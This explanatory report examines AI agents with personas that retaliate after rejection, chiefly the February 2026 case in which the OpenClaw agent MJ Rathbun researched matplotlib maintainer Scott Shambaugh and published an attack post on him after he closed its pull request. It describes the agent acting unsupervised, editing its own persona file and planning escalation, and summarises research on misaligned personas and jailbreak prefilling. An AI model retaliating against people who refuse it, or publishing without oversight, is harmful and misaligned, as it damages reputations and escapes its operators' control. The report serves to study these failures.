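# Retaliation after rejection by AI agents that play a proud or mission-driven character

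## What an agent with a persona is, and what counts as retaliation

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so some of the text it produces leads to actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or publishing a post. Many people who run such agents give them a character to play, with a name, opinions and sometimes a mission. These agents offer code to volunteer projects, post in forums and write to strangers, and people sometimes turn them down. In February 2026, one of them published an attack on a software maintainer who had closed its contribution. Retaliation after rejection means that an agent responds to a refusal or criticism with an action that harms the person who refused or criticised it.

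### From text to action

A language model takes text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. It can send or delete things only through the software around it, called the harness.

Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and other agents follow the same basic pattern. The harness combines instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text, the prompt. The model then outputs either a final message, which ends the turn, or a tool call. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of these rounds.

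A model's context is all the text it can read at a given moment, including tool results and the agent's earlier messages. In Codex, it also includes the reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes to itself before it acts. The harness feeds this trace back along with each tool call. The context has a maximum length, and when a conversation approaches it, the harness replaces the full text with a shorter version.

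### One cycle of an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is a free harness that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, originally as ClawdBot. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) report in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* that it collected over 179,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks. It runs without a central server on the machine of its operator, the person who sets up the agent, and works with models from several companies.

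Apart from the choice of model, OpenClaw agents differ largely in the contents of a folder of plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* page, AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md holds "Persona, boundaries, tone", IDENTITY.md holds the agent's name and manner, USER.md holds a profile of the user, and MEMORY.md holds long-term notes. SOUL.md is the persona file. MEMORY.md and the dated daily notes that the agent keeps beside it are memory files.

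Suppose such an agent's job is to contribute code to open-source projects, and a reviewer has just closed one of its contributions. Nobody is at the keyboard, so a timer starts the cycle. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, studied a version of OpenClaw in February 2026. By default, that version's harness started a turn every 30 minutes, called a "heartbeat", with a prompt to follow a checklist file and raise anything that needed attention. If nothing did, the agent replied with a fixed code, which the harness discarded. OpenClaw has since replaced the checklist file with an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check", according to its *Heartbeat migration* page. The job also runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider or the operator sets another interval.

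Next, the harness builds the model's context. In February it added the workspace files on every turn; the current version adds them on the first turn of each session. In both cases, the persona text is already in the context when the agent learns of a rejection.

The model then produces a tool call that fetches new notifications. The result comes back as text showing that the contribution was closed, with a sentence or two from the reviewer. The model writes some reasoning about this and produces another tool call, which might post a reply under the closed contribution, start work for a different project, or publish something on a website the agent controls. The harness runs the call if the settings allow it. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* page lists the steps of a run in order as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence (saving the record).

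The agent may also write itself a note about the episode, which is the main way the refusal carries over to a later session. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model "only remembers what gets saved to disk". When a researcher asked Ash, one of the agents in the February study, about a conversation from some hours earlier in another channel, Ash replied that it woke up fresh each session and kept only what was in its memory files. Agents can also rewrite these notes, and even their own persona file.

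The software permits all this, but actual agents may do much less. Shapira and colleagues ran theirs for two weeks on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and were surprised that the agents very rarely used timers or scheduled jobs to pursue a goal unaided. Humans started most of the actions. The agents kept asking for detailed instructions, including Ash, whose owner had told it to act autonomously. In February 2026 an agent could therefore respond to a refusal by publishing a post with no human involved in between, but these agents did not normally behave that way.

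### Why a character matters more here than in a chat

OpenClaw's default persona file, the *SOUL.md template*, is fairly bold. It opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It tells the agent to have opinions and to disagree, and invites it to update the file as it learns who it is. OpenClaw's guide to writing persona files lists "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule and says such rules produce "mush". The guide also warns that personality is not permission to be sloppy.

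A proud character that answers an insult with an insulting paragraph does little harm in a chat window, because the reader can close it. An agent with tools can send the same paragraph as an email or publish it as a post. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which predates agents of the OpenClaw type, points out that once an agent can use email, social media or a bank account, its "role-played actions can have real consequences", and that a person who has sent real money to a fraudster's account gets little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a part. Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer whom the agent attacked in February 2026, compares it to a burglary, where the householder does not care whether the intruder is a career criminal or someone trying out the lifestyle.

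In *MATRA*, a security analysis of OpenClaw, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in engineering terms. If a system can only read, a model that goes wrong can corrupt only the text it returns. An OpenClaw agent can change files, send messages as its user, alter database records and write false things into its own long-term memory. In the deployment they model, the agent runs tool calls without human confirmation, and the sandbox, a sealed-off environment that would limit the damage, is off by default.

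A character's lines can do harm only when the model writes them into a tool call, so an insult that stays in the reasoning trace harms nobody. Public attacks are probably the most direct way for those lines to cause real damage. To wreck a reputation, the model only has to write hostile text and pass it to a publishing tool, because the text itself does the harm. To wreck a server, it has to write correct commands, and playing a bad-tempered character doesn't help it do that.

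The default files contain restraints. The persona template includes the line "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for", and a mid-2026 version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* lists emails, tweets and public posts among the things to ask about first. An agent that followed these lines would not publish an attack on its own initiative. But the restraints, like the persona, are text in the prompt, and the model may give them more or less weight. OpenClaw acknowledges that memory can record the need for approval but does not enforce it, and that an operator who wants a hard limit has to use approval settings or sandboxing.

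### Slight, grievance, retaliation, escalation

These four words come from human quarrels, so each needs a meaning that an observer can check against a log.

A *slight* is a refusal, criticism or exclusion directed at the agent. It appears in the text the agent receives, as a closed contribution, a critical comment or a ban. A slight can be fair and courteous, as when a reviewer declines the agent's code with thanks.

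A *grievance* is text in the agent's context or memory that describes a person or group as having wronged the agent. For example, "The reviewer closed my contribution because he is afraid I will replace him" is a grievance, while "The reviewer closed my contribution because the project takes code only from people" is just a record. Anyone who can open the agent's files can tell the two apart. Usually that is only the operator, since outsiders see only what the agent posts.

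*Retaliation* is an action that harms the person behind a slight and that the agent's task does not require. Plenty of bad behaviour falls outside this definition. In the February study, Ash reset its email account and lost access to its mail after a researcher pressed it to delete a message about a secret. This was far out of proportion, but it harmed Ash's owner, not the researcher. Van hamme and colleagues describe a possible harm that involves no quarrel: a developer asks a model to cancel old unpaid bookings, the model leaves the "unpaid" condition out of its database command, and paying customers lose their bookings. An accurate bug report may embarrass a programmer who turned the agent down last week, but it isn't retaliation if the agent's task is to find bugs, because the task requires the report.

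The word "task" is the weak point, because almost any action can pass as serving the task if the operator has written only "improve scientific software". A better test is whether the work could have continued without the action. An agent can nearly always start its next patch without writing about the person who reviewed its last one.

The definition deliberately leaves out motive because logs don't show it directly. As a result, it might count a harmful action that followed a refusal only by coincidence. An experimenter can check for this by running the same agent through the same situation with the contribution accepted. That isn't possible for a single incident outside an experiment, where the best remaining evidence is whether the agent's own text refers to the refusal.

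*Escalation* is a series of two or more responses in which each is more harmful, or reaches more people, than the one before. An agent that attacks in its first reply has retaliated but not yet escalated. An agent that complains to the reviewer, then in the project's forum, then on social media has escalated, even if every complaint is mild.

Whether an agent feels anything when it does these things is an open question, and none of the definitions depends on the answer. Ash told a researcher that it was frustrated with its own failing email system, but it could have written that with or without feeling anything. Shapira and colleagues use words such as "believed" only to describe behaviour and self-reports, and make no claim about inner experience. Researchers can also study the mechanisms of retaliation without settling the question, because their results would be the same either way. They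 can swap the persona file and count how many attacks follow, delete a note from memory and run the next session again, or measure the model's activations while it processes a refusal.

### Four answers to one refusal

Suppose an agent submits a change that makes a function faster, and the reviewer closes it with a note that the project accepts code only from people. The agent could answer this refusal in at least four ways.

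| Response | What the agent does | Cost to the reviewer | Retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite appeal | Replies with new timings and asks whether its operator may submit the change instead | A minute's reading | No |
| Indignant comment | Replies in the same thread that the rule is unfair and the project is throwing away good code | Some unpleasantness | No, while it stays on the decision |
| Public attack | Publishes a post that names the reviewer and calls him insecure and dishonest | Damage to his reputation, time spent answering | Yes |
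| Pressure to reverse the decision | Campaigns for the contribution to be reopened, and stops once it is | Anything from nothing to a great deal | Depends on the means |

Every reply takes the reviewer time to read, so the definition needs a threshold, and the ordinary burden of reviewing is a sensible one. The indignant comment is close to that threshold. It may well express a grievance, but it criticizes a rule. If the agent also calls the reviewer a coward, it is attacking the person, and a thread that thousands of developers can read is public enough for that to hurt.

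Pressure is harder to classify. An observer can recognise it because it comes with a demand and stops when the demand is met. Some pressure barely burdens the reviewer, as when the agent collects comments from users who want the faster function. Pressure that works by harming him, such as a threat to publish an embarrassing post unless he reopens the contribution, is also retaliation, whatever its aim. Even if the operator asked the agent to get the change accepted, the task doesn't require reversing a refusal, because the change is a contribution to someone else's project and its maintainers may refuse it.

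A single post can be both a public attack and an attempt at pressure. It can disparage the reviewer and then call for the contribution to be reopened, so that the disparagement also serves as pressure. Shambaugh describes the February post this way, as an attempt both to damage his reputation and to shame him into accepting the code. Reopening the contribution would help to separate the two, because an agent that was only applying pressure would have no reason to continue, while an attack on the reviewer's character could continue anyway. Without such a test, a mixed post has two possible explanations. The agent may have been playing a character who answers an insult with an insult, or it may have kept pursuing a goal after someone told it to stop.

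## The matplotlib case of February 2026

The agent went by MJ Rathbun and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. It attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that users download about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh wrote four posts about the episode under the shared title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first on 12 February and the last after the agent's operator had come forward. The order of events is mostly clear because the agent left a public trail of code, comments and blog posts, but people still disagree about who decided to publish the attack.

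### The pull request and its closure

On Tuesday 10 February the agent opened a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* preserves a copy of the opening text. The agent proposed a faster replacement for one function that joins columns of numbers, to be used only where it had checked that the swap was safe. It reported time savings of 24% in one benchmark and 36% in another.

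The agent took its figures for those savings from the issue, the project's public description of the task, and hadn't measured them itself. Shambaugh had found the improvement, run the benchmarks and written the issue, and he says this took him longer than making the change would have. Maintainers leave small jobs like this undone so that new programmers can learn how the project works. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that this one was labelled "Good first issue".

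Shambaugh closed the pull request with a short comment, which the blogger DeepakNess reproduced. Shambaugh wrote that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was "intended for human contributors". Matplotlib also had a rule that a person who understands the change must take responsibility for any new code. The maintainers had adopted this rule because coding agents were sending them more poor contributions than they could review.

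He did not judge the code itself. The maintainers later discussed the idea and decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected it whoever had submitted it.

### Half an hour of research and an attack

The agent replied in the same thread about 30 minutes after the closure, by DeepakNess's estimate. It linked to a blog post about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping behavior" and told him that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib.

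In a second post, *Two Hours of War*, dated 11 February, the agent listed the commands it had used, some under the label "Research the target" (Rathbun, 2026). It fetched Shambaugh's GitHub profile, then searched for the issues and pull requests he had opened in matplotlib. It found at least seven accepted pull requests that made the library faster, including one with a 25% gain. It used these to allege hypocrisy, arguing that the project had accepted Shambaugh's 25% gain but rejected the agent's 36% gain, a figure Shambaugh himself had measured.

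According to Shambaugh, the agent also searched the wider web for personal information about him and used it to argue that he was "better than this".

The agent's attack, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", ran to about 1,100 words and was mostly about Shambaugh's motives. The agent claimed that he had seen a machine do his kind of work, felt threatened and closed the pull request to protect "his little fiefdom". It called this discrimination, and Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact. The agent knew the stated reason for the closure, that the task was there for people to learn from, but treated it as a pretext. Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* quotes a passage in which the agent mocks that reason.

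The post was retaliation. It took up Shambaugh's time and did some harm to his reputation, the agent could have gone on fixing bugs without it, and the agent said it wrote the post because its pull request was closed.

*Two Hours of War* reads like a work log. The agent described the attack under "Counterattack", between a description of the code change and notes on technical trouble. Its short list of lessons included fighting back. Its planned next steps included watching for Shambaugh's response, perhaps appealing to the other maintainers, and recording future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

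In one of the log's technical notes, the agent wrote that its first comment had a link in the wrong format, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. This detail matches what other people saw. DeepakNess copied the comment with a link that lacks the ".html" ending, and Willison copied it with the ending included.

The planned next steps would have been escalation, since an appeal to the other maintainers would have spread the accusation to more people. The second post by itself is a weaker example of escalation, because it repeated the same charges on the same blog and Shambaugh knows of no further attacks.

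### The apology and the days after

Other maintainers answered in the thread. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) quotes Jody Klymak's dry remark that AI agents were now doing "personal takedowns", and reports that Tim Hoffmann urged the agent to behave and try to understand the project's AI policy. In a long reply, Shambaugh called a public accusation of prejudice a wholly inappropriate response to a closed pull request, and offered the agent grace. He says he wrote the reply mostly for future agents that might read the page.

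The agent then apologised in the thread and in a new blog post. It wrote that it had crossed a line and would read project policies before contributing and focus its replies on the work instead of the people.

Press accounts differ on the days. The Register puts the closure on Tuesday and the apology on Wednesday. Mossdorf, in *WTF*, an article for the German site heise, puts the closure on Wednesday and the apology a day after the attack. The time difference may explain this, since an evening in the United States is already the next day in Germany. According to Shambaugh's reconstruction, the agent was active from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, published the attack eight hours into that period, and apologised before it ended.

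It isn't clear why the agent apologized. The objections in the thread may have been enough, but the operator also told it "you should act more professional" when it reported that its comment had been badly received. Nobody has published the time of that message. If it came before the apology, the agent was following an instruction, and the apology is poor evidence that an agent will back down without being told to.

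The agent kept sending code to other projects and blogging about it, and its operator let it run for six days after the attack without ever explaining why. In a comment on its website's repository, the agent wrote that its operator had told it to work things out with maintainers and not to waste tokens arguing, but only after the incident. In the same comment, the agent claimed to have deployed itself, so Shambaugh advises against putting much weight on it. He eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record.

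The damage was real but limited. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. He was also an unusually well-prepared target, because he knew what OpenClaw was, recognised the author as an agent, and spent hours that day writing his own account. In a March interview with an actuaries' magazine (Weiss, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*), he said that the post hadn't bothered him personally and that he did not consider it libellous. He worried more about readers who might come across it without knowing the background.

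The news site Ars Technica added to the harm by publishing quotations attributed to Shambaugh in its coverage of the story that an AI tool had made up. It later admitted that they were fabricated.

### The activity record

After Shambaugh asked for help with forensics, a reader named Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh then built and published a fuller data set. It shows one continuous 59-hour block of activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The pull request, the attack and the apology all happened during that period.

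Nobody works at a keyboard like that for 59 hours, so software must have been running the account for most of that time. This doesn't show that the software chose to attack. Shambaugh told Weiss that the attack took only one or two of the 59 hours and that someone could have been directing the agent for part of the time. The GitHub record doesn't include the operator's messages to the agent, which went through a different channel.

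The speed of the work has the same limitation. In about half an hour the agent looked through Shambaugh's history and wrote and published an 1,100-word post, and a second long post followed soon after. A person would have needed longer to do this by hand, but could have typed "write a post about this guy" in a few seconds and left the rest to the agent.

Shambaugh also tried to work out the operator's habits from the hours when the agent was active. This failed because the agent was often replying to other people, so its busy hours mostly reflected when American users were awake.

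### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack in a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs in open-source projects, fix them and open pull requests. It ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, so it had no access to the operator's personal data.

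The operator had told the agent to set up scheduled jobs for almost everything, including checking for mentions of its name and responding to comments. The operator also told it to build a website and blog often about its work and its interactions with people on GitHub, because the operator preferred reading a blog to getting messages. The operator's own messages were about five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

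The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. In the text that Shambaugh reproduces, a third statement literally says that the operator told the agent what to say, but the surrounding sentences make it much more likely that a "not" is missing because of a typing error.

If the account is true, the agent could have published its attack on the maintainer without a specific order, by the same routine it used for a post about a bug fix. It already had a blog, a standing instruction to write about its dealings on GitHub, and a scheduled job through which it would learn of the closure. OpenClaw's default instruction to check first would hardly have applied, because the operator had asked for public posts in general and had answered the agent's reports by telling it not to ask.

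That explains how the post could go online without anyone reading it first, but not why the agent wrote about Shambaugh's character instead of the project's policy.

### Shambaugh's odds

Once Shambaugh had the operator's statement, he considered three explanations and gave each a probability based on personal judgment, not calculation.

Shambaugh puts the probability of an autonomous attack, in which the operator neither ordered, reviewed nor approved the post, at 75%. He splits this between two possibilities, that the operator wrote a combative persona file or that the agent made the file combative by editing it, and thinks the truth lies somewhere between them. His evidence includes the 59-hour block, the speed, the factual errors and the blog that was already in place. The agent did everything through GitHub's command-line tool, which such agents use routinely. The agent's posts have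 the usual marks of machine-written prose, while the operator's statement wanders, has spelling mistakes and uses curly apostrophes instead of the straight ones in the posts. Shambaugh also thinks a troll would have kept going, whereas this agent apologised and attacked nobody else.

Shambaugh puts the probability at 20% that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout the 59 hours, and waited six days to come forward. The operator could also have invented both the statement and the persona file. Publicity is a possible motive, since OpenClaw was attracting a lot of attention and an agent that seemed to act alone would attract more. Profit is another, since someone created a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN within an hour or two of the story taking off on the forum Hacker News, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected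 opportunists.

The last 5% is for the possibility that a person posed as an AI and either wrote the attack by hand or produced it in an ordinary chat session. Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind by an agent, which slightly favours a human author. He also cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents.

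Much of this evidence distinguishes the 5% scenario from the other two but does little to distinguish the 75% scenario from the 20% one. We would expect machine-written prose, invented details and great speed whether or not the operator gave the order. The persona file is similarly limited as evidence. Shambaugh gives weight to the match between the version the operator released and one the agent posted, but the operator had access to both and could have made them match.

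He also reasons that an attentive operator would have removed the attack post after the apology. That point is shaky, because The Register found the post gone on 12 February and couldn't tell who had removed it. Mossdorf later found it online. Either someone took it down and then restored it, or The Register's reporter followed a broken link.

The better evidence for autonomy is circumstantial. The setup made it easy for the agent to post unsupervised, the agent had a record of unsupervised work, and nobody had much reason to expect that a quarrel over a minor speed-up would become famous. On this evidence, a 75% probability of autonomy seems reasonable, though a reader who distrusts anonymous statements could choose a much lower figure without ignoring anything in the record. Shambaugh told Weiss in March that the operator's story was "more probable than not".

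### The sceptics

Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but pointed out that it is trivial to prompt an agent to behave this way while keeping full control of it. The Register also acknowledged that a person might have written or prompted the post. The AI Incident Database, which reprints Shambaugh's first post, lists the case as incident 1373 with the word "Allegedly" in the title.

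Gizmodo argued the point at more length, before the operator had come forward. Its main evidence was an earlier post on the agent's blog, "Today's Topic", a fill-in-the-blanks template with slots for a topic, a key insight and an interesting finding that "changes how I think". Gizmodo thought this suggested that the agent had been told to produce excited first-person posts whether or not anything interesting had happened. If so, it concluded, the responsibility lay with a careless person and not with malice in the machine. It also warned that AI companies such as Anthropic benefit from stories in which AI seems uncannily independent.

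The operator's statement later supported part of this explanation by confirming that the agent had a standing order to blog often and reflect on improvements. An agent that has to find a lesson in every event will find one in a refusal, and *Two Hours of War* reads much like a post written to that template. But the order did not tell the agent to attack anyone. Gizmodo's explanation is consistent with Shambaugh's 75% scenario, in which a careless operator sets up the conditions and then stops paying attention. The two accounts differ mainly in tone and in where they put the blame.

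Some readers who commented on Shambaugh's blog argued that a person was behind the attack. One, who signed as Évelyne, thought it was too unlike the agent's other posts. She suggested that the operator had been enjoying the role of MJ Rathbun, took the refusal personally, and retaliated through the character. In that version, the operator acted out of wounded pride and used the agent only to write the post.

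Shambaugh had written that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to produce such a piece through their websites, so the agent's willingness was notable in itself. Another reader replied that nobody would ask for a hit piece in those words. They would ask for an emotional response to discrimination, which a model might well write. If so, the text is weak evidence of who wanted it.

Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than people think, because either agents attack people unprompted or anyone can now order an attack cheaply and without being traced. That is true of the harm, but the distinction matters a great deal for the causes of retaliation, because an attack that the operator ordered would only show that the agent followed orders.

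### Limits of a single case

The operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company would see everything the agent did. Nobody has established which model wrote the attack, so it is impossible to say whether the same model wrote the apology, or whether a particular company's training made the attack more likely. An abrupt change of tone between two posts could be due to a change of model.

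There are also no full logs. GitHub shows what the agent did in public, and the blog shows what it chose to publish, but the reasoning trace, the memory files and the operator's messages from that night are missing. *Two Hours of War* is the closest substitute, but the agent wrote it afterwards, for readers, so it can't show whether the model was trying to get its code accepted, punish Shambaugh, or just produce the day's blog post.

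The operator released a version of the persona file but could not say when two of its more combative lines were added. Without a dated copy, nobody can be sure that those lines were in the agent's context when it read the closing comment.

A single case also cannot show how often agents retaliate. By February people had installed OpenClaw on many computers, and a maintainer who closes an agent's pull request and hears nothing more has nothing to report. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, told The Register about two years of poor AI-written bug reports. He said the sender argues back almost every time he questions one, but he could not recall a personal attack. His experience is only loosely comparable, because he believed those senders were people pasting in AI output, and his project bans anyone who gets personal.

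The other rejections MJ Rathbun received would make a closer comparison. Anyone could count the closed pull requests that drew no attack in the activity data Shambaugh released. The later ones would be of limited use, because by then the operator had told the agent to act more professional.

### Later incidents

Other kinds of harm can easily be mistaken for retaliation. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) covers an August 2026 incident in which an agent reportedly removed someone from a waiting list. The agent harmed a stranger, but there is no sign that this person had refused or criticised it. The incident is closer to the cancelled bookings in Van hamme and colleagues' example.

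By late 2026, no one had assembled a well-known collection of cases. On 14 November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on Mastodon whether anyone was gathering examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. He expected both deliberate and unintended harassment to become more common, and he linked to one example, Shambaugh's.

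## How a persona description shapes the reply to a slight

If the operator's account is true, nobody told MJ Rathbun to attack Scott Shambaugh. The agent had a one-page description of a proud, outspoken programmer, and then it received a refusal. The way a language model uses a character description could explain how the refusal led to an attack.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offers one answer. It starts from the two stages of a model's training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. Predicting what someone in a story will say next requires some representation of what that person wants and believes, so the model learns to simulate many characters. In post-training, the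 company rewards replies that a helpful and honest assistant would give.

According to the persona selection model, a language model can already simulate many characters before post-training, which mostly selects and refines one of them. Marks and colleagues, who credit the general idea to earlier writers, call this character the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs or goals to the software but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel.

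This training makes the Assistant the most likely speaker, and an operator's persona file adds further evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues cite research in which system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) shifted the same internal measures of character that training shifts.

The main evidence for the persona selection model comes from odd side effects of training. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to slip security holes into code when users made simple requests. The model then began to express a wish to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the training requests openly asked for insecure code. The persona selection model explains both results. Someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is only doing what the user wanted. In another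 experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds later said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century.

Researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger after the harmful training, and they could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening that pattern. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have drawn on a type of character the model had already learned.

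AI characters have their own stock plots. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with making paperclips. Probably nothing in its training rewarded that goal, but it is a standard example in writing about AI takeover.

Marks and colleagues predict that if the Assistant believes it deserves moral consideration and that people have mistreated it, the model may portray it as resentful, and a resentful character might sabotage the company that made it. In their experience, Claude Opus 4.6 expressed some discomfort with being a commercial product but no resentment toward Anthropic.

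A fair criticism of much of this evidence is that the explanation came after the result. If training on insecure code had left the model's other behavior unchanged, a supporter of the theory could have said that most people who write insecure code are merely careless. The criticism applies less to the bird-name result, because people who use 19th-century bird names are mostly from the 19th century. Still, a theory that explains past surprises well may be much worse at predicting how a model will behave with a particular persona file.

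### How much of the behaviour the character explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour comes from the Assistant rather than from something else, and they describe a range of views.

In the operating system view, the model is a neutral engine that runs a simulation, and only the characters inside it have goals. At the opposite extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, in which the model has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. In the router view, which lies between these two, the model always speaks as some character, but training has given it a simple mechanism for choosing which one. That mechanism can serve an aim that none of the characters has, such as keeping users engaged.

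They also describe a possibility they call narrative agency, which matters a good deal for retaliation. The model may simulate a whole story as well as a character, and the story may have a direction. Their example is *Breaking Bad*, a television series about a teacher who becomes a criminal. An Assistant in a similar story could start out helpful and turn bad without having planned to, because that is how such stories develop.

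In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's sentence in a message where the user flips a coin to decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. It continued with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model gave both outcomes roughly equal probability across many versions of the test. So the Assistant's preferences can influence text that the Assistant isn't speaking. This counts against the idea that a trained model only predicts text, but it is consistent with the shoggoth, narrative and operating system views, so the question is still open.

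If the operating system view is right, someone who understood the Assistant and read the persona file closely could predict most of what the agent will do. Narrative agency would make these predictions less reliable, since a character with no vengeful traits might still end up in a revenge plot. Marks and colleagues also expect that much heavier post-training could give models goals that don't belong to any character. They saw no sign of the theory weakening during 2025, when post-training expanded greatly.

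### A mixture of characters

The idea of inferring a character has a simple mathematical form. Let c stand for a character that might be speaking. Then

P(reply | context) = Σ P(c | context) × P(reply | c, context), summed over all characters c.

The first factor is the probability that character c is speaking, given the context. The second is the probability that c would give this reply. A rare character can make an attack likely if the context strongly suggests that this character is speaking. For a common character to make an attack likely, it must attack fairly often.

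The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one character a model might play is an "embattled champion", a brilliant programmer whom lesser people keep trying to hold back, and that only this character ever publishes an attack. Without a persona file, the model has a 5% chance of playing the champion, or odds of 1 to 19. The operator then adds a file with two lines. The first describes the agent as the best programmer alive, and such a line is four times as common in texts about embattled champions as in texts about anyone else. The second tells the agent never to let people push it around, and such a line is five times as common. The first line therefore multiplies the odds by four, and the second multiplies them by five. Then a reviewer rejects the agent's work, which doubles the odds because champions are rejected more often than other characters.

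| What the context contains | Odds of the champion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No persona lines | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The line about being the best | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Both lines | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| Both lines and the rejection | 40 to 19 | 68% |
| The rejection but no persona lines | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |

If the champion answers a rejection with a public attack 10% of the time, the risk of an attack is 68% × 10%, or about 6.8%, with the persona lines and about 0.95% without them. The two lines make an attack about seven times as likely after the same rejection.

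Even with both lines in place, the agent responds without an attack about 93% of the time. An operator could run it for weeks, see several polite replies to rejections and conclude that the persona file is harmless.

The arithmetic treats the two lines as independent evidence. In practice, people who write one such line probably tend to write the other, so the second adds less than its ratio suggests. Real models also don't stick to one character, since each sentence they write joins the context and shifts the odds again. If the agent's first sentence after the rejection is a sneer that a champion is ten times as likely to write, the odds rise from 40:19 to 400:19, and the champion's probability is now 95%.

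A model tends to continue a reply in a way that is consistent with how it began, and people who try to get around safety training already exploit this. Marks and colleagues point out that many such attacks work by making the reply begin with something like an agreement to help. The most plausible continuation is then more help, even with a request the model would normally refuse. A reply that opens by accusing someone of prejudice should create similar pressure to go on accusing.

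### The MJ Rathbun persona file

Shambaugh published the persona file in full, as the operator gave it to him. It has about the same layout as OpenClaw's default, and much of it seems to come from OpenClaw's publicly available *SOUL.md personality guide*. The guide contains a prompt that users can paste into their agent to make it rewrite its own persona file to be blunter and funnier. Six of the rules in MJ Rathbun's file match that prompt closely, some almost word for word.

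| MJ Rathbun's file | OpenClaw's default | The ready-made prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | "You're becoming someone." | Nothing similar |
| Just answer, with no pleasantries | Skip the pleasantries and help | The same rule |
| Have strong opinions and stop hedging | Have opinions | Almost the same words |
| "Don't stand down" | Nothing similar | Nothing similar |
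| Be resourceful, with swearing | Be resourceful, without swearing | Nothing similar |
| "Brevity is mandatory" | Be concise when needed | The same words |
| Call things out | Nothing similar | Almost the same words |
| Swear when it lands | Nothing similar | Almost the same words |
| Be funny | Find things amusing or boring | Almost the same words |
| "Champion Free Speech" | Nothing similar | Nothing similar |
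| One "real rule": don't be an asshole or leak private things | A list of boundaries | Delete rules that sound corporate |
| "Just be good and perfect!" | "Just... good." | "Just... good." |
| The agent may change this file | The same | Nothing similar |

The overlap between the ready-made prompt and MJ Rathbun's file is too close for chance, though it isn't certain that the prompt was public before the operator set up the agent. A switch in pronouns suggests that a model rewrote the prompt. The original is in the operator's voice and asks the agent to speak up "If I'm about to do something dumb". In MJ Rathbun's file, the agent promises to speak up if "you're" about to do something dumb, although the rest of the file addresses the agent as "you".

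Apart from the borrowed rules, the file is mostly about status and conflict. It calls the agent important and a god. It tells the agent not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", which presupposes that someone will try. It also tells the agent to always support free speech, which makes an argument about a closed pull request seem to be about a larger cause. "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" are the two lines that the operator could not date, and the agent may have written or altered either of them. The spelling mistake in "Your a scientific programming God!" looks like a human's.

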